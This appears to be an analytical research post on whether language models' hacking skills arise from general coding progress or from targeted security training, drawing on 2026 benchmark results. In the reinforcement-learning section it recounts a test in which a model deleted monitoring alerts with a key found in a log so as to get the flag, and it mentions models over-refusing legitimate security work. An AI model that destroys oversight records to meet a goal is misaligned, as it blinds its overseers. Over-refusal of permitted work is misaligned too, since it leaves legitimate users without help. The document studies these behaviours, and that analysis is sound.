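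The third explanation is that some offensive skills are different from programming. The V8 sandbox results are good evidence for this, since models that could write and debug complex software, and even corrupt memory in a controlled way, could not get past the sandbox. However, a distinct skill doesn't necessarily require targeted training. If Mythos Preview had little or no practice at writing exploits, which Anthropic's wording leaves open, a model can acquire even this skill as a byproduct. If it did practise, the same results would favour the spillover-plus-training claim.

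Most of the lags also closed quickly, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that these skills require specific training, unless several developers added that training at about the same time. No model could complete AISI's expert-level CTFs before April 2025, and a year later AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. "Cooling Tower" went from unsolved to solved in about a month, between two versions of one model. Given how quickly these skills improved, there is good reason not to assume that evasion will stay at its current level.

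For now, evasion is the best candidate for a skill that general progress doesn't improve. Models succeed at it about half the time, so they have learned something about it. Developers have little reason to teach it, because customers who want their software repaired don't need an agent that hides from monitoring tools. A lack of training would explain the flat scores, but so would a few nearly impossible tasks. A developer could find out which explanation is right by penalising a model during training for every alert it sets off, then testing it against monitoring tools it had never seen. The developer might not want to release the result, because it could help attackers avoid detection.

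## What happened when a developer left cyber tasks out of training?

If hacking ability is a byproduct of general skill, a model trained without security tasks should still get better at hacking as its general skills improve. Anthropic says it trained three models this way and released them in 2026: Claude Opus 4.8 in May, Claude Sonnet 5 in June, and Claude Opus 5 in July. Sonnet 5 remained poor at hacking, but Opus 5 became very good at it. Opus 5 nearly matched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest hacking model at the time, at finding flaws, but was clearly worse at turning them into exploits.

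Anthropic released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in June 2026, and only vetted partners can use it. According to the system card, the public gets the same underlying model under the name Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that detect hacking requests and pass them to Opus 4.8.

### Anthropic's account of where the skill comes from

In October 2025, Anthropic described its models' CTF skills as byproducts of general development. It thought the ability to patch flaws was emerging in the same way and that focused research could improve it further.

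Six months later, Carlini and colleagues called Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits a "downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They argued that the same improvements help a model both patch flaws and exploit them.

Those statements explain where skills came from, but Anthropic did not describe a decision to leave cyber tasks out of training until the summer. The Sonnet 5 system card says that Anthropic did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, goes further and says that the company "intentionally avoided" cyber tasks in training both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic had not mentioned this in May, when it described Opus 4.8's training data and cyber results.

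### Four tests of the same models

Anthropic switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests and ran the same four tests on all of these models except Mythos Preview, which took only three.

The Firefox 147 test measures exploit development. The model gets 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla fixed in version 148. It works on a stand-alone copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that would contain an attack on the real browser. The model has to pick a promising crash and build an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere, which JavaScript alone can't do. It gets half marks for controlling a register, one of the small storage slots in the processor, and full marks for a working exploit. The model gets five attempts at each group, 250 in total.

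OSS-Fuzz, named after a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software, tests whether a model can both find and exploit flaws. The model gets a fully patched program and an entry point for feeding it input, but no hint about where a flaw might be. The current version uses about 830 entry points from 228 projects. The lowest passing grade is for causing a memory error, and the highest is for gaining complete control over what the program does. Anthropic's April results came from about 7,000 entry points, so they aren't comparable with later results.

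ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Anthropic ran most models ten times on each flaw, for 410 runs per model, and prompted the model to keep going in five of the ten. CyScenarioBench is Irregular's private set of scenarios involving long attacks on simulated networks. Anthropic ran nine of the scenarios, so its figures differ from those Irregular has published.

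| | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: control of a register or better | 13.2% | 68.8% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: working exploit | 0% | 8.8% | 52.4% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz: any memory error | 54.5% | 38.5% or 61.5% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: programs completely controlled | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: average capabilities reached, of 16 | 4.18 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 9.90 | 10.80 |
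| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 runs | 0 | 2 | 99 | – | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: scenarios completed | 3.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% | – | 47.0% |

Anthropic has published two OSS-Fuzz figures for Opus 4.8. The model found a memory error on 38.5% of targets according to the system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but on 61.5% according to those for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. The figures add up to 100%, so somebody probably swapped the successes and the failures. The higher figure is more plausible, because Anthropic ranks Sonnet 5, which succeeded on 54.5% of targets, slightly below Opus 4.8 on this test. The success rate therefore probably rose from 61.5% with Opus 4.8 to 79.4% with Opus 5, which is considerable but much less than a doubling.

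### From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

Opus 5 came out 57 days after Opus 4.8. It produced 131 working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts, up from 22 for Opus 4.8, and 99 complete ExploitBench exploits, up from 2. On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 took complete control of a program four times and got within one grade of it on six more targets, while Opus 4.8 never took complete control.

If Anthropic's account of the training is accurate, a model that had never practised security tasks could write exploits for two browser engines. That is very hard to reconcile with the claim that hacking ability requires training on such tasks.

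The model's other skills improved as well. Opus 5 scored 79.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software, up from 69.2% for Opus 4.8. On FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard engineering and science tasks done from a command line, the score rose from 21.1% to 43.3%. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the long-term trend on the company's general capabilities index. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had been on the trend.

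Still, exploit development improved more than coding did. Odds (successes divided by failures) give a better comparison than percentages, because a model that already scores 69% on a test has fewer percentage points left to gain. The odds of producing a working Firefox exploit rose about elevenfold, while the odds of success rose by a factor of 2.9 on FrontierBench, 1.7 on SWE-bench Pro and 1.6 on CyScenarioBench.

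One likely reason is that an exploit has to work completely, so small improvements at each stage multiply. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 gained control of a register in 172 attempts but finished the exploit in only 22 (13%). Opus 5 finished 60% of the attempts that got that far. In its launch post, Anthropic describes Opus 5 as much better at checking its work and trying again until it succeeds. In one example, it was asked to rebuild a machine part from a drawing it couldn't view directly, so it wrote a computer vision program to read the pixels. This persistence isn't specific to security, but it should help a great deal with a half-finished exploit.

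### The case of Sonnet 5

Sonnet 5 shows that a good coding model can't necessarily hack. Anthropic reports clear gains in coding over its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits on Firefox, OSS-Fuzz or ExploitBench and completed only 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench scenarios. A developer that left out cyber tasks and stopped at this level of general ability would have a model that finds many memory errors but can do little to exploit them.

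Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most cyber tests. The share of OSS-Fuzz targets with any success rose from 31.6% to 54.5%, and the average number of ExploitBench capabilities rose from 3.07 to 4.18. But on CyberGym, where the model gets a description of a known flaw and has to trigger it, the success rate fell from 65.2% to 52.7%.

This fall is hard to explain if hacking ability rises with general skill whatever the training contains. One possible explanation is that Sonnet 4.6 had more security training. Anthropic had trained its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, to find vulnerabilities and had used CyberGym to measure the results. If Sonnet 4.6 kept that training and Sonnet 5 didn't, the difference could have caused the fall on CyberGym. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened.

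Another possible explanation is that Sonnet 5 declined some of the tasks, since switching off the classifiers doesn't remove the caution a model learns in training. In a separate test of cyber requests in Anthropic's coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more harmless ones. The share of CyberGym tasks in which the model caused any crash also fell, from 79.3% to 65.4%. That could be because Sonnet 5 sometimes didn't try or because it was less capable, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it refused.

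### Equal at coding, unequal at exploits

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are about equally good at programming, so comparing them provides a different test. If hacking is just coding with a different goal, they should hack equally well.

Anthropic publishes many coding scores for Fable 5 but not for Mythos 5. Since the two share an underlying model, Fable 5's scores are a good substitute unless its classifiers interfere.

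| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro: repairs to real software | 69.2% | 79.2% | 80% (Fable 5) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual: repairs in nine programming languages | 84.4% | 89.5% | 86.6% (Fable 5) |
| DeepSWE: long software tasks written for the test | 59.0% | 68.8% | 69.7% (Fable 5) |
| FrontierCode: changes good enough to merge into a project | 46.5% | 53.4% | 53.5% (Fable 5) |
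| ProgramBench: rebuilding a program from its compiled form, first session | 80% | 83% | 84% (Mythos 5) |
| FrontierBench: hard command-line tasks | 21.1% | 43.3% | 33.8% (Fable 5) |
| Anthropic's general capabilities index | 155.5 | 162.1 | 161.3 (Mythos 5) |

Opus 5's large lead over Fable 5 on FrontierBench is not reliable. When Anthropic ran the test itself, Fable 5's classifiers intervened in 26% of attempts and passed the work to the weaker Opus 4.8. On the other coding tests, the models are within three points of each other. Their index scores are also effectively tied, with error bars of four or five points on each side.

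Mythos 5 is clearly better than Opus 5 at building exploits. It built a working Firefox exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. Of the attempts in which each model got control of a register, Mythos 5 finished 98% and Opus 5 finished 60%. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic had been most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into exploit primitives and combine those into a complete attack, and that Opus 5 is weaker at this.

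The other exploit results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. On ExploitBench, the gap between 99 and 132 complete exploits is small compared with the rise from 2 to 99. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5 took complete control of 13 programs, compared with four for Opus 5. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in 20.

The Firefox test may also exaggerate the difference, because its 250 attempts don't involve 250 separate flaws. A model starts with one group of crashes but may choose which crash to develop, so a model that recognises the easiest flaw could exploit it repeatedly. That would still be a skill, but a narrower one than exploiting many different flaws.

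Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. The OSS-Fuzz results support this, since both models found a memory error on about 80% of targets. However, Mythos Preview scored 76.7%. Three strong models with such similar scores may have found nearly everything there is to find, in which case the test couldn't show a difference between them. Anthropic draws the same conclusion from the Firefox test, but it is less justified there because the model is given the crashes and doesn't have to find anything.

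Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos Preview also suggests that Anthropic's Mythos models have some extra ability at exploitation. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the general index in July, and Mythos Preview scored 158.3 in May. If exploitation ability depended only on general ability, Opus 5 should have done at least as well as Mythos Preview on exploitation tests. It was slightly ahead on ExploitBench but well behind on Firefox and OSS-Fuzz. The comparison is rough because Anthropic recalculates the index for each release and based the May figures on only 11 benchmarks. Anthropic also warns that the index is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks.

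### Long attacks on simulated networks

Opus 5's weakness at exploitation didn't hurt its performance in AISI's simulated network attacks. AISI tested an early version of the model on three cyber ranges and gave its findings to Anthropic for the system card. AISI judged Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview about equally capable of attacking a small, poorly secured company network once they had access to it.

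Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, in eight of ten attempts. Mythos 5 had completed it in six of ten, but the difference means little with so few attempts.

"Doing Life" is a newer range with some basic defences: antivirus software on every machine, old and insecure network protocols switched off, and signed traffic that an attacker can't alter unnoticed. No model had completed all 23 steps. Opus 5 reached step 22, the furthest of any model, and both Mythos models reached step 21, but Opus 5 completed fewer steps on average than either of them.

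On the industrial range, "Cooling Tower", Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 but fewer than Mythos Preview, which remained the only model to finish it. Oddly, Mythos 5 did worse on this range than Mythos Preview, the model it replaced. AISI drew no strong conclusion about industrial attacks from the results.

These ranges rely on weaknesses that are common in real networks, such as outdated software, reused passwords and configuration mistakes. An attacker who can use them doesn't need to corrupt a browser's memory, which probably explains why a model that is weaker at exploits can do equally well here. CyScenarioBench seems to be an exception, since Mythos 5 completed 47.0% of its scenarios and Opus 5 completed 33.7%. Its networks respond to the attacker, while AISI's ranges only record alerts. Mythos 5 may be better at handling those responses, but Anthropic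 reports only overall completion rates, so we can't tell where Opus 5 failed.

Anthropic also ran ExploitGym, a test of building exploits. Anthropic says Opus 5 improved substantially on Opus 4.8 and came close to Mythos 5 when each model had two hours per flaw. It doesn't make the same claim about the six-hour runs, so Mythos 5 may have used the extra time better. Each model also judged whether its own exploits used the intended flaw, which makes the counts of successful exploits less trustworthy.

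### Was Mythos 5 trained on cyber tasks?

We can't use the gap in exploitation to measure what security training adds, because we don't know whether Mythos 5 received any. In its launch post for Opus 5, Anthropic says that Opus 5 trained without cyber tasks and, shortly afterward, that Mythos 5 is better at exploitation. This might suggest that Mythos 5 trained on cyber tasks, but Anthropic never says so in the post. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the training data and the cyber results without mentioning cyber training. For Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues say only that they did not explicitly train these abilities.

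Suppose first that neither Mythos model had any cyber training. The gap must then have another cause, and size is the obvious candidate. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi describes Mythos as larger than Opus or Sonnet. Opus 5 also costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which is weak evidence that Opus 5 is the smaller model.

It isn't obvious why a larger model would be better at exploits but not at coding. Perhaps exploitation depends more on obscure details, such as how a particular engine arranges its memory, and a larger model retains more of them. Mythos 5 also beats Opus 5 in some other specialised areas. It scored 66.0% to Opus 5's 59.8% on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, and Anthropic considers it the stronger model for long biological research projects. These results make size, or some other general difference, a more likely explanation than security training. But Opus 5 and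 Fable 5 scored within a point of each other on Humanity's Last Exam, a test full of obscure specialist questions, so retaining more details can't be the whole explanation.

If Mythos 5 did train on cyber tasks, the gap would support the spillover-plus-training claim, but it would still combine the effects of that training and of any difference in size. It would also suggest that the training helped much more with exploitation than with discovery.

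When Anthropic left cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training, it may also have dropped ordinary programming exercises that came too close to security, such as those involving corrupted memory. Part of the gap would then exist because Opus 5 missed practice that any normal coding model would have had. We can't rule this out, because Anthropic had already tried to reduce the cyber skills of Opus 4.7, the model before Opus 4.8.

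Refusals are a less likely cause. Anthropic found that Opus 5 cooperates with misuse less than any other model it tested, and the results don't distinguish refusing to write an exploit from being unable to. But in the Firefox test, Opus 5 gained control of a register in 218 of 250 attempts. It was obviously trying in those cases, and it would be strange for it to refuse so often after getting that far.

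A single sentence from Anthropic about what Mythos 5 trained on would settle more of this than another benchmark could.

### Could Opus 5 have learned to hack anyway?

Opus 5 may have picked up some of its skill from material that Anthropic doesn't count as cyber tasks.

Opus 5 was trained partly on text from the public internet, and its knowledge extends to May 2026. By then, Mozilla had fixed the Firefox 147 flaws, Carlini and colleagues had described Mythos Preview's success at exploiting them, and Lee and Brumley had published ExploitBench. Opus 5 may therefore have read about the flaws in both tests. OpenAI suspected that memorization had inflated GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, and memorization could also have contributed to some of Opus 5's 99 exploits.

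The scores are compatible with this suspicion. Opus 5's biggest gains over Opus 4.8 were on Firefox and ExploitBench, which use publicly known flaws. Its gain was much smaller on CyScenarioBench, which is private, but that benchmark also tests a different skill, so memorization isn't the only possible reason for the difference. The OSS-Fuzz results are harder to attribute to memorization because the programs were fully patched, so a model couldn't simply repeat a published attack on an old flaw. Opus 5 still took complete control of four of them, while Opus 4.8 had controlled none, so at least some of the improvement in exploitation must be real.

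Coding practice is another possible source. Early users reported that Opus 5 was particularly good at difficult debugging. In one case, it traced a bug in a popular package manager to its root cause and fixed an edge case that the project's own patch had missed. If it learned this by fixing bugs in training, some of those bugs were probably vulnerabilities. That would hardly weaken the byproduct claim, which says that ordinary coding practice is enough. But a developer that wants to keep hacking ability out of a model couldn't remove such exercises without losing some of the practice that makes the model a good programmer.

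Anthropic also trained Opus 5 on text written by other AI models, which it doesn't name. If one of those models was a Mythos model trained on security tasks, Opus 5 could have learned some of that model's methods from the text.

### What Anthropic gains from the claim

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the conclusion. If hacking ability emerges without deliberate training, Anthropic is harder to accuse of building a hacking tool on purpose. Competitors would also soon have similar models, which makes Anthropic's warnings to defenders more urgent. And Anthropic can more easily justify releasing a model to the public if it says it avoided training the model on cyber tasks.

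Anthropic's statement about Opus 5 seems unlikely to be simply false, because many employees would know and the company has published it twice. The greater risk is that Anthropic uses "cyber tasks" in a narrow sense. AISI's tests provide independent evidence of what Opus 5 can do, but not of what it was trained on. Their results are also less favourable to Anthropic than those of its own tests. Anthropic said in its launch post that Opus 5 remains behind Mythos 5 in offensive cybersecurity, while AISI found the two about equal at attacking small networks.

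### How far behind was Opus 5?

The gap in exploitation looks smaller when measured in time. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Opus 5 about three and a half months later, on 24 July. Opus 5 caught up with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, averaging 10.14 capabilities to 9.90, although it had up to 12 hours per run and Mythos Preview may have had only five. Opus 5 still trailed on Firefox and OSS-Fuzz.

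Whatever gave Mythos Preview its advantage therefore put it roughly three and a half months ahead on one test and further ahead on the other two. How much further is hard to say, but Opus models had gone from 8.8% to 52.4% on Firefox in under two months, and Mythos Preview's 70.8% was not far above that. If that pace continued for a few more months, a general-purpose Opus model trained without cyber tasks would have the capabilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April.

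## How much does deliberate security training add?

Opus 5's results suggest that a developer can get a capable hacking model without training it on security tasks. Measuring how much such training adds is harder. The ideal comparison is between two copies of one model that differ only in security training. Companies usually compare a new model with an older one, but the new model has also had months of other improvements.

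OpenAI comes closest to the ideal comparison, because it has released security-trained versions of general models and tests both. The training seems to help with some kinds of exploit development but much less with other skills.

### Why security suits reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs an easy, reliable way to score thousands of attempts, and many security tasks have one. A computer can check whether the model captured a flag, triggered a known flaw, or wrote a patch that stops a crash, so nobody has to judge whether the model's explanation is persuasive.

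Patches are the least clear-cut to check. A patch can stop a crash by removing code the program needs, so the check must also confirm that everything else still works. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on patching, it had Claude compare each patch with a human-written one, and Claude judged 15% of them equivalent. That figure may understate the share of correct patches, because there is often more than one correct way to fix a flaw.

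In reinforcement learning, a model also learns from failed attempts, because it produces its own and the check labels them. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* that published accounts of attacks describe the attempt that worked and leave out the many that failed. A model that learns only from such accounts rarely sees a suspicion turn out to be wrong, which may be one reason models raise so many false alarms.

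An automatic check rewards any route to the flag, though, including ones the designers never intended. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was supposed to get through a network without setting off too many alerts. It set them off anyway, found a key in a log file, used the key to get into the system that stored the alerts, deleted the alerts and collected the flag. OpenAI then closed the loophole, but a training exercise with the same loophole would have rewarded the model for using it.

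### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, Anthropic had a small team train it in defensive skills such as finding and patching flaws, but not in advanced exploitation. The model then solved 76.5% of the Cybench challenges at least once in ten attempts. Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had solved 35.9%.

We can't credit the whole rise to the small team, because Anthropic had released Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 in the meantime, and the comparison includes that general progress.

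The comparison with Opus 4.1 is more informative, because that model was only two months old and cost more to use. Sonnet 4.5 did better on Cybench with one attempt per challenge than Opus 4.1 did with ten. It also did better on CyberGym, the test of reproducing known flaws. Two months of ordinary progress seem unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the models may have been more than two months of progress apart, because Sonnet 4.5 belonged to a new generation and Opus 4.1 was an update to an older one. Anthropic's post has no score for Sonnet 4.5 without the security training, which we would need to measure how much that training added.

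*Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation*, which the testing company Irregular carried out with Anthropic, covers vulnerability research, network attacks and evasion (hiding from monitoring tools). Irregular found that the model had improved in nearly all categories and at nearly all levels of difficulty. If the security training had caused most of the improvement, we would expect to see it mainly in the skills that the training targeted, and Anthropic doesn't list evasion among them. General progress therefore probably caused a good part of the improvement. However, Irregular doesn't give the size of each gain, and evasion could be one of the categories that didn't improve.

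Sonnet 4.5 still failed most of Irregular's hard challenges. Sometimes it identified several possible solutions, some of them correct, but tried none, either because it had low confidence in them or because the number of options sidetracked it. This looks more like a lack of practice at completing attacks than a lack of knowledge.

### What "directly trained" meant for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls it the first model the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". The announcement doesn't explain the phrase, give examples of the tasks, or say how many there were or when in training OpenAI used them. Taken literally, the phrase covers finding flaws but not exploiting them. It also implies that OpenAI's earlier models had no direct training of this kind, although they may have practised other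 security tasks.

The earlier models therefore make a useful baseline. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) said that general improvements were carrying over into cybersecurity. If direct training adds a lot beyond that, GPT-5.3-Codex should have improved more at security than at other things. The table shows the scores from the February announcement, with the change in the odds of success.

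| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro: repairs to real software | 56.4% | 56.8% | 1.0 |
| SWE-Lancer: freelance programming jobs | 76.0% | 81.4% | 1.4 |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 67.4% | 77.6% | 1.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0: command-line tasks | 64.0% | 77.3% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld-Verified: use of a desktop computer | 38.2% | 64.7% | 3.0 |

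The model improved more at capture-the-flag (CTF) security challenges than at software engineering, but less than at using a command line or a desktop. Since models attempt CTFs through a command line, the CTF gain may come largely from better command-line use.

OpenAI's system card, published the same day, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor on professional-level CTF challenges. This may be compatible with the figures in the announcement. The system card's score is based on 12 attempts per challenge, and if the announcement's figures are based on fewer, the model may have become more reliable without solving any new challenges.

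On CVE-Bench, the test of attacks on web applications, the score rose from 87% to 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts.

The clearest gain was on OpenAI's own cyber ranges, where GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. The newer model passed five that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, and failed one that it had passed. An older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had already passed two of those five, so only three were new. In the first, the model had to detect that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and break in. Earlier models had done this only when the testers gave them the necessary memory addresses. In the second, it found a flaw in a network service by probing it, although the designers had expected it to look the flaw up online. The third mostly required persistence with an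 unreliable connection. Training in finding vulnerabilities could well have helped with the first two, but it is hard to see why it would help with the third.

Irregular's results, which OpenAI includes in the system card, suggest the opposite. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 72% of attempts at vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 80% for the standard GPT-5.2. The slight fall is surprising because this category is the closest to what OpenAI had trained for. But the models used different scaffolds, which could easily account for a few points.

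The training may have helped in ways that these tests mostly don't measure. OpenAI ran CVE-Bench without giving the model the applications' source code, and the ranges involve attacking running systems. If the training taught the model to spot flaws in source code, we would need a test that has it read source code to see the improvement.

Dahiya and colleagues gave several models 150 functions and asked whether each was vulnerable. Among the six general models, "Codex 5.3", which appears to be the OpenAI model discussed above, raised the fewest false alarms. It flagged 15% of the harmless functions, while the others flagged between 28% and 46%. We would expect this if OpenAI's security training had worked, but the other companies may have given their models security training too.

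### The same model with extra security training

OpenAI's cyber models are better evidence, because OpenAI builds each one from a general model and tests the two side by side. It previewed the first, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May 2026 for use by vetted defenders. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained the model primarily to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test.

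The full version followed in June, and this time OpenAI said the model was more capable as well as more permissive. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives three comparisons.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws | 81.8% | 85.6% | 1.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro: finding flaws and demonstrating them | 63.1% | 69.8% | 1.4 |
| ExploitGym: turning known flaws into working exploits | 25.95% | 39.5% | 1.9 |

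With deliberate security training, the odds of building a working exploit nearly doubled, while the other gains were modest. General progress can add at least as much. Anthropic says it trained both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 without cyber tasks, yet the odds of producing a working Firefox exploit rose about elevenfold from one to the other, in under two months. The tests are too different to compare the two increases directly.

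#### Skill or willingness?

Some of GPT-5.5-Cyber's lead could come from GPT-5.5 refusing tasks that the more permissive model attempted. OpenAI doesn't give refusal rates for these tests.

Results for the next generation suggest that refusals matter less in benchmarks than in ordinary use. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it built on the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. On an internal set of advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and Sol completed 1.5%. Yet Sol beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Sol would have scored close to zero if it had refused as often there, so it evidently writes exploits in a contained test even though it refuses nearly all such requests from users.

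So the two models differ in skill as well as in what they refuse, but the security-trained one isn't always better. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym and on an internal test in which a model searches current open-source software for unknown flaws, demonstrates the worst harm it can do with them and rates their severity. It did worse on a second internal test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes this to the model's shorter, less detailed reports.

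On ExploitBench, the gap between GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol narrowed when OpenAI raised the limit from 300 turns to 600, so GPT-5.6-Cyber may need more turns to do the same work. OpenAI also notes that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason longer than Sol and uses more tokens. Part of its lead on ExploitGym may therefore come from working longer on each flaw.

OpenAI judged that the training improved performance on some of the specialised tasks it targeted, but not enough to move the model from the company's "High" category of cyber risk to "Critical".

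#### What the training is worth in months

We can measure the value of security training in months of general progress by seeing how soon a new general model catches up with an older security-trained one. Sol, the new general model, beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on the test of finding and reporting flaws. GPT-5.5 came out in late April and OpenAI published this result on 10 August, so general progress overtook the extra training within about three and a half months of GPT-5.5's release.

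That test gives points for good reports, so it may understate how much the training improved the hacking itself. ExploitGym would be a better test, but OpenAI had switched to a new internal version by August, so the June scores may not be comparable with later ones.

More seriously, these comparisons measure only the effect of *additional* security training. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.3-Codex to find vulnerabilities, and it may have trained GPT-5.5 and Sol to do the same. A model could easily improve more from its first security exercises than from later ones. If so, a comparison with a model that had no security training would show a larger gain.

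OpenAI also reports flaws that GPT-5.6-Cyber has found in real software, including more than 400 in one operating system's kernel that could give an attacker greater privileges, and two in V8 that together let an attacker escape its sandbox. But OpenAI doesn't report what Sol found in the same searches, so we can't tell from these finds what the training contributed.

OpenAI evidently thinks specialised models are worth building. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published in November 2026, introduces another, trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. Better hacking is only one reason to build such a model. Vetted defenders also want one that doesn't refuse their work, and OpenAI wants one that stays out of systems it has no permission to attack.

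### Small models built for security

The largest effects of security training appear in small models on narrow tasks. Cisco continued pre-training Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on 8 billion tokens of security text. It then used the result to train two models, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares both with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained from the same starting model for general use.

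| Test | Meta's general version | Cisco's direct version | Cisco's reasoning version | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the type of weakness in a flaw report | 53.1% | 70.4% | 75.3% | 72.8% |
| The same, with recent reports | 47.3% | 61.6% | 70.4% | 70.1% |
| Multi-step questions about threats | 33.5% | 36.4% | 41.1% | 64.3% |
| General security knowledge (SecBench) | 74.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 88.8% |
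| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 82.3% | 82.3% | 79.9% | – |

The reasoning version matched GPT-5, a far more powerful model, at naming types of weakness. The version that answers directly already showed most of the gain on the older reports, so the gain can't all come from learning to reason. Security text, or the security questions in the later training, must have helped a lot.

In the rest of the table, Cisco's models remained far behind GPT-5 on the multi-step questions and gained nothing in general security knowledge. Naming the weakness in a report is a labelling task with a fixed set of answers, and training examples are plentiful because public databases contain many thousands of labelled reports. Specialised training can apparently teach a small model a task like that without making it better at security in general.

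None of the ten security tests in the report involves attacking anything. Cisco has a commercial interest in security models, but it designed this one for analysts who investigate threats, and Yang and colleagues don't claim it can hack.

#### The case for security-specific models

Dahiya and colleagues argue more boldly that general models are not ready for security work and that the field needs models built for it. They work at SuperIntel, which builds such models and has two of its own in the comparison.

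In the test of 150 functions, each model had to classify each function as vulnerable or not and name the type of flaw. SuperIntel's defence model scored an F1 of 0.873, and Codex 5.3, the best general model, scored 0.833. (F1 combines missed flaws and false alarms into one score, with a maximum of 1.) The defence model got 131 functions right and Codex 5.3 got 125. A lead of six functions is too small to support much of a conclusion about how companies should train their models.

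The general models did worst on functions written in C. Four of the six caught at least 95% of the vulnerable ones, but at most 58% of their reports were correct. If half the functions are vulnerable, a model that flags every function will catch 100% and be right half the time, so these four could barely tell vulnerable functions from safe ones.

Part of the defence model's advantage comes from SuperIntel training it to answer "benign" when in doubt. It missed more of the vulnerable functions than four of the general models. The eight models in the study also don't include the 80-billion-parameter open model that SuperIntel started from, so we can't tell how much the security training added.

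The test is also a poor measure of attacking ability, because the models judged each function only by reading it. An attacker's agent, like Mozilla's, can run the program and discard any suspected flaw it can't confirm, so a low false-alarm rate helps it much less. It also has to choose which of a program's thousands of functions to read, and then build an exploit.

SuperIntel tested attacks separately, on five web applications with 118 known flaws, and the results give little support to the case for specialised models. When Dahiya and colleagues replaced Claude with their attack model in the company's own testing software, the attack model found a similar number of flaws. Its main advantage was over GPT-5.4, which refused legitimate security tests in two or three runs out of five, so a model that had only learned to refuse less might have done as well.

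### Does security training improve coding?

So far there is little sign that training models to break software also makes them better at building it. If it did, developers would have a commercial reason to provide security training even if they had no interest in security.

Cisco's direct version scored the same as Meta's general version on HumanEval, and the reasoning version scored 2.4 points lower. The margin of error is about three points, so the loss may not be real. Another security-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.7%, also within the margin. But HumanEval consists of short, self-contained programming problems, and someone who has spent months studying vulnerabilities wouldn't necessarily be better at those. Any benefit should show up in debugging large programs.

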